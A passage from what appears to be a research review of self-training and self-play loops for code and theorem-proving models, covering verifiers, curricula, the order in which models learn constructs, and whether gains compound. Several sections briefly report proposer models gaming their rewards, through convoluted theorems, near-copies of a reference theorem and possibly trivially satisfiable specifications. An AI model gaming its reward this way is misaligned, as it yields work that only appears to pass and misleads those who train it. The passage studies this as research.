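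Training the proposer probably contributed little to this. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, starting from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the overall average dropped from 46.8% to 45.4%. Replacing the changing selection of past tasks in the prompt with a fixed prompt lowered it more, to 43.8%. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports a rerun on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with three random seeds, in which training with the difficulty reward gave 56.9% on coding and 47.7% on mathematics. Training only the solver gave 55.0% and 48.0%, but in a single run.

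The executor's filter matters far more. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar loop on Qwen3-4B-Base with output prediction as the only task. Accuracy started at about 14% and rose to 71% with the filter, but fell to 0.2% without it, even though the rewards still came from real program runs. Without the filter, the proposer had filled the pool with programs whose output depended on random ordering, number formatting or side effects, so there was often no stable answer to learn.

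Pu and colleagues then rewarded the solver for agreeing with its own other answers instead of for being correct. With the filter in place, accuracy still reached 67%. It was 65% when they admitted 20% of the programs that failed the filter, but fell to 0.4% when they admitted 40%. However, a strict filter can't keep new problems coming. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool and learning stalled, which they attribute to the proposer running short of new problems of suitable difficulty.

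### One model writes both solutions and tests

Predicting outputs is quite different from ordinary programming, where problems are described in English and solutions are checked with tests. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write the problems, solutions and tests. In their method, Sol-Ver, the model writes problems inspired by random snippets of open-source code. Removing duplicates left 103,280 problems. For each problem, the model writes several programs and some test inputs. It then works out the expected output for each input several times, and the test uses the most common answer.

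If at least one program passes all of a problem's tests, Sol-Ver counts both the program and the tests as correct and fine-tunes the model on them. A second stage uses direct preference optimisation on pairs to make the accepted program or test more probable relative to a rejected one. Over three rounds, the model's score rose from 18.2% to 27.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 38.6% to 41.0% on MBPP. Its accuracy at predicting test outputs improved more, from 20.1% to 41.5% on LiveCodeBench and from 42.7% to 51.8% on MBPP.

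Agreement between a program and a test is weak evidence when both come from the same misunderstanding. One of the model's problems was to find the number of whole minutes in a given number of seconds. In the first round, its test gave 3 as the answer for 3,781 seconds, instead of 63. Since 3,781 seconds is one hour, three minutes and one second, the model seems to have misread the problem and given only the minutes part, as on a clock. A program based on the same misreading would return 3 and pass, while a correct program would fail, and both would enter training with the wrong labels. In this case the model corrected the test over the next two rounds, changing the answer to 61 and then to 63.

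The overall figures suggest that many wrong programs still passed the model's tests. On LiveCodeBench problems, the tests accepted 20.8% of known wrong programs at the start and 18.6% after three rounds. On MBPP, the share fell from 12.8% to 9.6%. The model improved much more at giving correct expected outputs in its tests than at writing tests that catch wrong programs.

Requiring full agreement at least lets Sol-Ver drop problems on which none of the model's programs and tests agree. Only 45% of problems had an agreeing pair in the first round. When Lin and colleagues also used programs that passed only some of the tests, the number of preference pairs doubled to 25,525, but the LiveCodeBench score after that round was 22.4% instead of 26.0%. When they used the original model's tests to rank its programs, its MBPP score fell from 38.6% to 35.0%. Ranking selects a program for every problem,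 even when no program agrees with the tests.

### Propose, Solve, Verify

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, replaced tests with proofs. Their method, PSV, uses Verus, a tool for proving that programs in the language Rust meet a formal specification. The specification has preconditions, which say what inputs the program may receive, and postconditions, which say what must be true of the output. One for finding the largest number in a list could look like this:

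```rust
fn largest(v: &Vec<i32>) -> (r: i32)
    requires v.len() > 0,
    ensures
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < v.len() ==> v[k] <= r,
        exists|k: int| 0 <= k < v.len() && v[k] == r,
```

The specification requires a list with at least one element, and the result must be in the list and no smaller than any element. The solver writes the program together with hints for the proof, such as a statement of what stays true each time a loop repeats. Verus turns all this into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic theorem prover.

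A round of PSV works as follows.

1. The current solver makes ten attempts at every specification collected so far, and Verus checks them.
2. The original model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, trains on the verified programs, with at most one per specification. This is expert iteration without tree search.
3. Each specification gets a label from its pass rate: easy at 80% or more, medium from 20% to 80%, hard below 20%, and impossible at zero.
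4. The proposer reads twelve labelled specifications, three from each class, and writes a new one at a requested difficulty. Requests divide equally among the four classes.
5. Duplicates and malformed specifications drop out, and the rest join the collection.

The proposer's parameters never change. It adapts only through the examples and labels in its prompt, which makes it much simpler than the trained proposer in Absolute Zero.

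Wilf and colleagues compared PSV with the same expert iteration on a fixed set of specifications and with AlphaVerus, an earlier system that they ran by prompting alone. In the first three rows of the table, the loop started from the benchmark's own specifications, without their solutions. In the last two, it started from Dafny2Verus, 274 problems translated from another verification language, and the benchmark was new to the model. All figures are pass@1.

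| Benchmark | Prompting | Fixed specifications | PSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus, used in training | 24.1% | 34.5% | 65.6% |
| MBPP, used in training | 6.5% | 3.8% | 36.8% |
| HumanEval, used in training | 7.2% | 5.6% | 19.1% |
| MBPP, unseen | 6.5% | 11.0% | 25.3% |
| HumanEval, unseen | 7.2% | 11.0% | 16.2% |

The second row shows that training on a fixed set can fail badly when the model rarely solves the problems in it. The verified version of MBPP has only 78 problems, so such a model gets almost nothing to train on, while new specifications gave it problems it could solve. On Dafny2Verus, pass@10 was 63.4% both for prompting and for training on the fixed set, but 80.1% for PSV. The gains on unseen benchmarks, which are a better test of general skill, are smaller but still substantial.

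The ablations, in which they removed one component at a time, used Dafny2Verus as the starting set.

| Version (pass@1) | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
| Fixed examples in the proposer's prompt | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% |
| Training on unverified programs | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Training on the new specifications without verification helped about as much on MBPP as training on the old ones with verification. Fresh examples in the prompt helped by making the proposals more varied. With them, 45% of proposals were unique, compared with 29% under a fixed prompt, and the solver trained on more than twice as many solvable specifications.

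The difficulty labels only roughly controlled how hard the specifications were. Specifications requested as easy had an average pass rate of 55%, those requested as medium 45%, and those requested as hard 36%, with a wide spread in each group. Asking only for hard specifications did slightly worse overall than asking for all four levels, and asking only for easy ones did even worse.

More rounds also helped when the total number of new specifications stayed the same. With 1,000 specifications, pass@1 on Dafny2Verus was 21.0% after one round and 42.3% when they were spread over five. With 4,000, the figures were 28.0% and 46.9%. Part of the difference may come from extra sampling, because the solver tries the whole collection again in every round.

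### What a proof guarantees

Verus is sound, which means that every program it accepts meets its specification on every permitted input, barring bugs in Verus and the tools it relies on. The false-positive rate in the precision formula is therefore zero, which a test suite can't guarantee, and precision is 100% however rarely the model succeeds.

Verus is incomplete, meaning it also rejects some correct programs. No checker for a general-purpose language can be both sound and complete, and Verus often rejects a correct program that lacks the right proof hints. These false negatives do more harm in online training, so Wilf and colleagues chose fine-tuning on accepted programs over methods such as GRPO.

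Soundness guarantees only that an accepted program meets its specification. If the specification for finding the largest number in a list left out its last line, Verus would correctly accept a program that always returns the largest 32-bit integer. A precondition that no input can satisfy is worse, because every program then meets the specification. PSV's filter wouldn't catch either case. It replaces the program's body with a stub that Verus accepts without checking, so it tests only whether the specification is well formed. Such specifications would probably be labeled easy, but easy ones stay in the training set too, and a model could exploit this by learning to seek them out.

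A model can also learn the wrong things from precise, demanding specifications. When Wilf and colleagues raised the number of proposals per round from 4,000 to 32,000, again starting from Dafny2Verus, the score on unseen MBPP problems rose from 21.8% to 32.0%, but the HumanEval score barely changed, going from 14.4% to 14.3%. Verus had proved all the additional solutions correct, so errors in them can't explain the difference.

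### Steering towards useful problems

A difficulty target doesn't solve this, because a problem can be hard for uninteresting reasons. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, which used theorems in Lean instead of programs. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, it drifted towards long, convoluted statements. Eventually, over 80% of them had conclusions that joined several claims with "or". Freezing the proposer prevented the drift, but the solver soon learned all it could from the frozen proposer's problems.

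Their remedy was to show the proposer a theorem that the solver had not yet proved and ask for a simpler, related one. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored each proposal for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward was this score multiplied by the difficulty reward. Much as in the self-training loop, the solver trained on correct proofs of theorems it solved at most half the time. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts at each. The solver had practised on those same theorems throughout, so the result measures its progress through a fixed list and is weak evidence of its general ability.

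*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to code, using online reinforcement learning. It uses 146 real contest problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B never solved in 100 samples, even after ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer writes an easier variant of one of these problems, and the variant must have a solve rate between 30% and 70%. It then writes a harder version of that variant, with a solve rate between 10% and 50%, without seeing the original problem again. A filter rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones. This raised pass@20 on LiveCodeBench by 2.5% over an unguided loop like Absolute Zero, and the model solved some of the 146 problems. Reinforcement learning on real contest problems did about as well overall.

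Another option is to estimate directly what a problem would teach. *CompassPlay* describes a reward based on gradients, where a gradient is the direction in which the parameters would move in training. If g is the gradient from a proposed task with its verified solution, and h is the gradient from a set of reference problems, the proposer's reward is

cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The gradient-based reward is close to 1 when training on the task would push the model in the same direction as training on the reference problems, and close to 0 when the two are unrelated. Two tasks with the same solve rate can therefore receive very different rewards. With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics over the same number of training steps. But computing gradients takes time, and with equal computing the lead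 shrank to about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

The proposer can also exploit the gradient reward. In a Lean version, the proposer was given the theorem whose proof served as the reference, and by the 75th iteration 96% of its eligible proposals were near-copies of that theorem. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept the share below 0.5% from the 60th iteration on.

### Varied, solvable and hard enough

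| Work | Keeping problems varied | Making sure they are solvable | Making them hard enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haluptzok and colleagues | Random training puzzles in each prompt | The model has found an answer | Filter for trivial answers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Past tasks in each prompt, three task types | Running the proposer's program gives the answer | Reward for a low but non-zero solve rate |
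| Lin and colleagues | Random code snippets in each prompt | A program passes the model's own tests | No explicit control |
| Wilf and colleagues | New selection of specifications in each prompt | Verus has accepted a program | Labels from pass rates, four target levels |
| Bailey and colleagues | Each proposal starts from an unsolved theorem | Lean has accepted a proof | Difficulty reward times the guide's score |
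| Jana and colleagues | Filter for similar proposals | Solve rate within a set range | Two ranges, the second harder |

Most of these methods confirm that a problem is solvable only by solving it, so they can't distinguish an impossible problem from one that is too hard for now. Absolute Zero is an exception because its proposer writes the program first, so every valid task has a known answer even if the solver never finds it. Absolute Zero still gives no reward for a task the solver never solves, but a self-training loop could use that task by training on the known answer, much as CodeIt does with relabelled puzzles.

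When researchers have tested variety and difficulty separately, variety has mattered more. Using a fixed prompt lowered Absolute Zero's score by 3.0 points, while leaving the proposer untrained lowered it by 1.4. In PSV, a fixed prompt caused a 10.6% relative drop in the score, averaged over all benchmarks and values of k, and removing the difficulty labels caused a 5.6% drop. However, both comparisons used small models and fairly short training, and the drift that Bailey and colleagues observed became serious only over a long run.

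## In what order do models pick up programming concepts?

In a self-training loop, models tend to first learn constructs that can solve some problem almost by themselves, and later learn to combine them. A construct here is any reusable piece of programming, such as a loop, a sorting step or a test for odd numbers. The clearest evidence comes from small systems that start with no knowledge of programming. Pretrained language models have already seen most constructs in human code, so for them the order is mainly about which combinations become reliable first.

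### How one construct brings others within reach

The loop trains only on accepted programs, so a construct enters the training data when a program that uses it passes the verifier. After retraining, the model uses the construct more often, including in programs for other problems. It also combines the construct with a second one more often, and some of these programs solve problems that neither construct could solve alone.

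The odd-numbers problem needs two constructs: a test for odd numbers and a way to track positions. Suppose the model uses the test in 10% of its programs and tracks positions in 1%, independently. Both then appear in 0.1% of programs, and a hundred samples have a 9.5% chance of including at least one such program. Easier problems, such as adding up all the odd numbers in a list or picking out every second element, need only one of the two constructs. If training on these problems raises the rates to 50% and 5%, then both constructs appear in 2.5% of programs, and the chance rises to 92%. Raising only one of the rates fivefold would give 39%.

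The order in which a model learns constructs therefore depends on the set of problems as well as on how often the model uses each construct at the start. A model can learn a rare construct early if many problems need little else. But if a construct solves problems only when combined with another, the model has to happen upon that combination first, however simple the construct is.

Assuming that the two constructs occur independently is pessimistic, because the model can learn to use them together once the accepted set includes programs that contain both. The pair then occurs more often than the product of their separate probabilities.

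### Starting from random programs

In *Alien Coding*, Gauthier, Olšák and Urban (2023) ran a loop that started with random programs and used no human code for training. The problems came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public collection of more than 350,000 number sequences. To solve a sequence, a program must generate every term the encyclopedia lists for it.

The programming language has only 14 symbols, including the numbers 0, 1 and 2, two variables, basic arithmetic, an if-then-else operator and three kinds of loop. For example, loop(x × y, x, 1) starts at 1 and multiplies by each whole number from 1 to x, which gives the factorial of x. Another loop, called compr, lists the numbers that pass a given test, in increasing order.

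Each iteration of the main runs works as follows.

1. A translation network reads every sequence and writes 240 candidate programs for it. In the first iteration, the programs are random.
2. A checker runs each program and compares its output with the whole encyclopedia, so a program written for one sequence can count as a solution to another.
3. For each solved sequence, the system keeps the shortest program and the fastest one.
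4. The network trains on the solved sequences and these programs.

The random programs solved 3,771 sequences. The longest run, which combined several networks trained on different parts of the data, had solved 78,118 after 190 iterations. It took three months on a server with four graphics cards. A run with one network reached 46,707 after 100 iterations. The programs also grew longer on average, and the team gradually raised the length limit for training programs from 50 symbols to 140.

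In an earlier version of the system, described in *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch* (2022), the first round of training raised the number of solved sequences from 993 to 9,431. Gauthier and Urban attribute the increase to two changes in the network. It had learned roughly what programs for encyclopedia sequences look like, and it had started to take the target sequence into account, so searches for different targets tried different programs. The total reached 27,987 after 25 rounds. The last round aimed at only 160 sequences but added 187 new solutions, so some of its programs must have solved sequences other than their targets.

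The system also invented a technique for getting round the limit of two variables, and its history shows the mechanism well. The technique packs two whole numbers, a and b, with a at least as large as b, into the single number

a(a + 1)/2 + b

This numbers the pairs (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (2,0) and so on from zero, so (3,1) becomes 7. Unpacking 7 means subtracting 1, then 2, then 3, which leaves 1. Since 4 is too large to subtract from 1, b is the remaining 1 and a is 3, the number of subtractions.

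Each part of the unpacking also solves an encyclopedia sequence by itself. The system solved the sequence of b values (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on) in the first iteration and the sequence for a − b in the ninth. Both programs thus entered the training data as solutions before any longer program combined them. One later program that combines them adds up the fifth powers of a number's proper divisors. A human programmer would use three variables: the number, the next divisor to try and the running total. The system's 94-symbol program packs the first two into one variable and unpacks them inside the loop.

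Gauthier and colleagues also followed 24 successive programs for the prime numbers. In the 26th iteration, six solutions contained one of these programs. By the 83rd, the count across all versions was about 700, because many other sequences are built from primes. The table shows how many solutions contained each of four versions that list primes by trying out divisors.

| Iteration | 25 symbols | 33 symbols, but faster | 19 symbols | 17 symbols |
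|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 7 | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| 46 | 0 | 11 | 256 | 0 |
| 59 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 179 |
| 83 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 360 |

This turnover results from the rule for keeping programs. The 33-symbol version ran more than five times as fast as the 25-symbol one, and another new version was two symbols shorter, so the old program was no longer the fastest or the shortest and was dropped as a solution for primes. It remained for a while inside programs for other sequences, but as the network generated the newer versions more often, it rewrote those programs too. The concept of a prime therefore spread while particular ways of writing it disappeared, which also narrows the range of programs in the training data.

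### The verifier sets the syllabus

A model can only build on constructs that the verifier accepts, so changing the verifier can change what the model learns next. For the first 158 iterations, Gauthier and colleagues mostly used a quick check. Programs that ran out of time got a second, longer check only if they were the shortest to produce a particular run of correct opening terms. In the 159th iteration, they gave every program the longer check. The number of new solutions rose from 178 to 860, including solutions to hundreds of sequences that combine primes with remainders.

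The network had trained for only one more iteration, so the longer check must have caused most of the jump. Gauthier and colleagues think the quick check had been rejecting many programs that use compr. It allowed compr to list only 20 numbers, while the longer check allowed 200 and took six hours per iteration instead of 45 minutes. In earlier experiments on APPS, rejecting correct programs did little harm as long as every problem kept some accepted ones. Here the quick check had probably rejected most programs of one kind, and more samples of that kind would have failed too.

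The checker also accepted some wrong programs. The earliest programs for primes use a test based on Fermat's little theorem, which accepts an odd number n if dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Every odd prime passes this test, but so does 341, which is 11 × 31. These programs counted as solutions because the encyclopedia's list of primes stops before 341.

Such errors were fairly common. For about half of the solved sequences, the encyclopedia has a separate file with another 100 terms. Among the programs that finished in time, 90.6% of the shortest and 77.5% of the fastest got these terms right. A common mistake was to approximate a number such as π accurately enough for only the early terms.

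The choice of which correct programs to keep also affects later learning. When Gauthier and Urban kept a random solution for each sequence instead of the shortest, the system solved 8,796 sequences in four rounds of training, while three ordinary runs solved between 9,747 and 10,139. They ran the random version only once, but the gap is larger than the spread among the ordinary runs. Short programs may help because they contain fewer useless parts for the network to copy.

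The starting language matters even more. Gauthier and colleagues tried a language with only four symbols: zero, add one, subtract one and a loop. After 20 iterations, the system had solved 9,965 sequences, compared with 28,463 with the usual language and the same type of network. Building the number one million by adding one takes at least a million steps, so the time limit ruled out any program that needed a number that large. Both languages can express multiplication, but it runs fast enough for the checker only in the larger one.

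### Giving a useful piece a name

The integer-sequence system mostly writes out every part of a program in full each time, whereas human programmers turn a useful piece into a named function and call it. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that does this by itself, so the order in which it learns concepts is easy to read from its library of functions.

In each cycle, DreamCoder first searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. It then looks for pieces that these programs have in common and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions. Finally, it trains a neural network on the solutions it has found and on random programs written with the library, so that the network can guide the next search.

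DreamCoder often has to rewrite programs before it can find the pieces they share. A program that doubles every number in a list may look quite different from one that subtracts 1 from every number. DreamCoder can rewrite both as an operation applied to each element, then extract the shared part as the function programmers call map.

On tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned `filter`, which keeps the elements that pass a test. It used `filter` to build a function that finds the largest element of a list, then used that function to build one that finds the nth largest. It then sorted lists by taking the largest element, the second largest and so on. Sorting takes five function calls with the learned library, compared with 32 using only the original functions.

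Shorter programs are much easier to find. Ellis and colleagues estimate that search difficulty is roughly proportional to the number of likely choices at each step raised to the power of the program's length. With 15 initial functions, a program of 32 calls is one of 15^32 possibilities, or about 4 × 10^37. If the library adds 20 functions, a program of five calls is one of 35^5, or about 50 million. The added functions increase the choices at each step, but shortening the program reduces the number of possibilities by far more.

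In another experiment, DreamCoder started with recursion and a few basic operations from the 1959 version of Lisp, and learned to solve 20 introductory programming tasks. It first defined fold, which works through a list to produce one result, as when adding up numbers, and then unfold, which builds a list from a starting value. It then defined its other list functions, including map and filter, in terms of these two. On a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, it first learned vector operations and later the inverse-square form shared by Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. It had learned 93% of the set after eight cycles.

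Part of this order is unavoidable, since a routine can't call another that doesn't exist yet. The order also depends on the starting point. DreamCoder began with map and fold in the list-sorting experiment but had to invent them in the Lisp experiment. Ellis and colleagues report that library depth, the number of layers of routines calling other routines, is correlated with the number of tasks solved (0.79). Depth and tasks solved both tend to grow as training continues, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that deeper libraries cause the improvement. Better evidence is that the system solved fewer unseen tasks when the library-building phase was removed.

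Named pieces of code don't always help much, however. Gauthier and colleagues let their network define abbreviations in two further runs, and each run added fewer than 2,800 solutions to those of the main run. They call the results inconclusive because neither run had reached 100 iterations.

Lázaro-Gredilla, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond imitation*, got a similar result with robots. The robot had to infer a concept, such as "move the leftmost object to the top", from pairs of before-and-after images and express it as a program for a simulated eye and hand. They tested 546 concepts using explore-compress, a method that searches for programs in order of probability, fits a simple statistical model to the programs it finds, and uses that model to guide the next search.

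An exhaustive search first found 16 of the shortest programs. The first full iteration brought the total to 107, and each later iteration found longer programs that the previous one had missed. The system also discovered uses for its parts that nobody had pointed out. To move one object to where another had been, it kept the simulated eye on that position after the other object had gone, so the eye served as a memory.

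The number of concepts found depended heavily on what the statistical model could learn. One version learned only how often each instruction appeared in successful programs. With a search budget of a million programs, it found no new concepts, or seven when it could also define subroutines (named sequences of instructions). Another version learned which instruction tends to follow which, and it found 525 of the 546 concepts. Subroutines helped this version only modestly.

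The frequency-only version, like the odd-numbers example, assumes that constructs appear independently. Its failure suggests that much of the benefit of training on accepted programs comes from learning which constructs go together. Language models learn these patterns very well, which may be why explicit names help less once a neural network writes the programs.

*Towards Self-Improving Language Models for Code Generation* (Defferrard, Rainone and colleagues, 2024) applied expert iteration to small language models that started with random parameters and trained without human-written code. As a model learned more about programming, its search became more efficient and solved harder problems. Self-training can therefore start without human code, at least on problems simple enough for an untrained model to solve by search.

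### A long wait, then mastery

Progress on a difficult type of problem can be very uneven. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a pretrained model until it almost always solved a family of problems it had almost never solved before. They used GRPO, the online reinforcement learning method described earlier, so their result is only indirect evidence about the self-training loop.

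Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called DELTA, in which each family of problems calls for much the same skill. One group of families comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for describing the factories, so no model had seen programs in it before. A factory can remove a colour from the front of the tape, choose a route according to that colour, or add a colour to the end. In the family they studied most, the factory has to accept tapes that contain a particular pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

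Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems, with 128 attempts at each. These 12,800 failures suggest that its average success rate was at most about 0.02%, though not necessarily zero. Sun and colleagues tried three ways of training it.

- With a pass/fail reward, the model got nowhere, because no attempt passed.
- With a reward for the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no fully correct programs.
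- With the partial reward first and the pass/fail reward afterwards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose rapidly. The trained model solved essentially all the test problems.

The model may have been learning during the long flat stretch. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 programs. If only 0.1% of these were correct, the model would still have seen about 350 correct programs over the 450 steps. Steady growth from a very low rate can also look like a sudden discovery, because the early gains are too small to see on an ordinary graph. For example, a success rate that doubled every 50 steps would take 450 steps to go from 0.002% to 1%, and only 300 more to pass 60%. The 0.1% rate and the doubling time are illustrative.

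A pass/fail self-training loop would get stuck at the same starting point, since its accepted set would be empty. It could use a similar warm-up by first accepting programs that pass some of their tests. Zhou and colleagues' gain from half-passing APPS programs suggests this can work. Sun and colleagues also saved successful attempts and added up to three of them when the same problem came up again, which brings online training closer to expert iteration. With this change, the breakthrough came earlier, but the model took longer to reach full reliability.

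Training on easier problems can replace the warm-up, but their difficulty alone doesn't determine what a model is ready to learn next. After some basic Manufactoria problems, one version of the model practised matching patterns such as repeated groups of colours. Another practised reading colours as binary digits and comparing the number with a threshold. The two kinds of problem were about equally difficult, but only the pattern-matching practice led to mastery of the target family, which also involves finding patterns.

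Even with the warm-up, the model never wrote a fully correct program for a harder Manufactoria family called PREPEND. Its partial credit rose a little and then levelled off.

In a second experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It trained on six separate skills, such as handling a rotating container, a moving container or gravity. The success rate again stayed close to zero before jumping to about 70% near step 200. The trained model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of the skills, although it had never trained on such combinations and had solved almost none before training. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of insight, such as recognising starting conditions that make the motion repeat perfectly.

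Sun and colleagues suggest that code combines well because a program can join two modules without a new idea. This agrees with the two-construct example. But even a model that has learned all the necessary parts may not find a solution that requires looking at the problem differently.

### Models that already know the constructs

Pretraining exposes a code model to many loops, sorting routines and primality tests before its first round of self-training. So although the random-start experiments show that self-training can build up such constructs from almost nothing, they don't show that a pretrained model follows the same path. It may have covered much of that path during pretraining. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) presents evidence that skills emerge during pretraining in a similar order across models, with simple skills generally coming before those that depend on them.

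A round of self-training may mostly change how often such a model picks the right construct for a problem. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) builds this view into its theory by assuming that a language model has a fixed collection of skills and that training on verified answers only changes which skill it selects at each step. Supporters of this assumption base it on experiments with reasoning models. DELTA is a difficult case for the assumption, although a model learning a new factory language could still draw on old skills, such as working with simple state machines.

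Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed the order of learning in pretrained models more closely. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target number. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers and sorted the solutions by shape.

Balanced solutions, such as (A + B) ÷ (C − D), became reliable first. Solutions with most of the operations on the right, such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), were the hardest. The table shows how often the models' four-number answers were correct when the last operation was a division.

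| Shape of the answer | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | 88% | 91% |
| Three on the left, one on the right | 77% | 83% |
| One on the left, three on the right | 61% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute this to language models writing their answers from left to right. In the last shape, the model has to commit to the first number and the division before it has written the complicated part. They found a different order when they used supervised fine-tuning, so the puzzle itself can't be the whole explanation. The self-training loop combines sampling with fine-tuning, so it is unclear which order the loop would follow.

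They also removed the pattern A ÷ B + C, and all the four-number patterns that extend it, from the training puzzles. The model learned these patterns anyway, starting with the three-number one. It could already write all of them before training, but very rarely used them on puzzles where they worked, so training seems to have taught it mainly when to use a pattern. On five-number puzzles, which were absent from training, the smallest model soon produced most patterns at least once, but took much longer to get any given pattern right 80% of the time.

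Practice on combined problems can carry over to longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on prompts that join two problems into one, then tested them on prompts that join three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after training on the original separate problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. These models presumably had most of the separate skills already but lacked practice at using one result in the next step.

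Few studies follow a pretrained model's skills from one stage to the next. *One to More, More to One* (2026) comes close, tracking success rates on individual training tasks for agents that repair software. After reinforcement learning, the agents were fine-tuned on repairs. Their success rates then rose on 1,211 of the 2,769 tasks, stayed the same on 978 and fell on 580. Each rate comes from a limited number of attempts, so some of the changes are probably due to chance. But a steady rise in the average doesn't mean that a model keeps every skill it has gained.

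Success rates by task still don't show which constructs the agents learned, because a task can need many constructs and different tasks can share them. It would be more direct to count how often each construct appears in each round's accepted set, as Gauthier and colleagues did for primes. With a pretrained model, the count would have to start at round zero, so that constructs it already used often would not look newly learned.

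## Do the gains build on one another or run out?

Gains often build on one another for two or three rounds, but there is little evidence that they keep accelerating or take a model beyond what the round-zero model could reach with enough samples. In the weak sense of "compounding", each round adds to the last because a better model produces better training data. In the strong sense, the gains per round grow, or the model solves problems that the round-zero model could not solve even with very many samples. Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether self-training compounds, partly because they use the word in different senses.

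### A climb over three rounds

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* gives evidence that the gains build on one another. Zhou and colleagues ran their game-project loop, with its strict launch check, for three rounds. On the 25 briefs from unseen kinds of game, the clean-launch rate rose from 8.8% before training to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2% after successive rounds. They repeated the three rounds with three training seeds, which set the random choices made during training, and the average rates were 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7%.

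Each round also produced more training data than the last, with 67, 123 and then 186 accepted projects covering 48, 77 and 101 of the 111 training briefs. To separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity, Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with the same number of projects for the same briefs, but from a later model. Training on these projects gave a clean-launch rate of 22.4%, compared with 13.6% when the projects came from the starting model. The later model's projects were therefore better training data, which is compounding in the weak sense. The rate was still well below the full second round's 30.9%, so having more projects and covering more briefs probably helped too.

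Averaged over three seeds, the gain grew every round, from 4.5 points to 13.1 and then 17.3. An 8-billion-parameter model's gains also grew, as its success rate rose from 3.5% to 6.2%, 9.3% and 17.0%. A low starting rate can produce this pattern even if every round has the same effect on the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If each round doubled the odds, a rate of 8.8% would rise to 16%, 28%, 44%, 61% and 76%, so the gains would grow for four rounds and then shrink. Three rounds are too few to tell this curve from real acceleration.

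The gains were also smaller for projects that followed their brief. Out of every hundred candidates, the number that both launched and followed their brief rose from 5.0 to 7.4, 12.4 and then 14.4, by the separate judge's count. The third round added 11.3 points of clean launches in the main run, but only 2.0 points of launches that also followed the brief.

On the introductory APPS problems, where programs had to pass every test, the gains shrank in the second round. The first round raised pass@1 by 5.3 points on 150 test problems, and the second raised it by 2.6, even though the number of training problems with at least one accepted program had grown from 527 to 660.

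None of this shows that the trained model can do anything the starting model couldn't. Zhou and colleagues drew 512 new attempts from the starting model on each of the four briefs it had failed 32 times, and 15, 23, 3 and 5 of those attempts produced projects that launched cleanly. The trained model had managed 17, 25, 6 and 8 in only 32 attempts per brief. Zhou and colleagues call this a gain in efficiency, not reach, so they claim compounding only in the weak sense.

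### Slowing gains and a crossover

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tests the strong sense. The model sees two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a date, and writes a program for it in a small special-purpose language. An exact interpreter then checks the program on examples the model hasn't seen. The round-zero model was a Qwen3-4B already trained on programs with up to three parts. Strozzi ran two rounds of self-training without a stronger model, using only the newest accepted programs each time. The easy test set has 200 tasks with programs of up to three parts, and the hard one has 200 with up to four.

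Strozzi ran the whole procedure four times. On average, pass@8 on the easy set rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the hard set, it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8. The second round's gain was smaller than the first's on both sets in all four runs.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one of these runs.

| Model | Easy, 8 samples | Easy, 64 samples | Hard, 8 samples | Hard, 64 samples |
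|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round zero | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The trained model solves more tasks than the round-zero model with 8 samples per task but fewer with 64, a reversal called a pass@k crossover. With 64 samples, the trained models from all four runs solved 6 to 13 fewer tasks on the easy set and 7 to 15 fewer on the hard set. A gap of six tasks in 200 could easily be chance, and the comparisons are not independent because they all use the same measurement of the round-zero model, but the gaps are all in the same direction.

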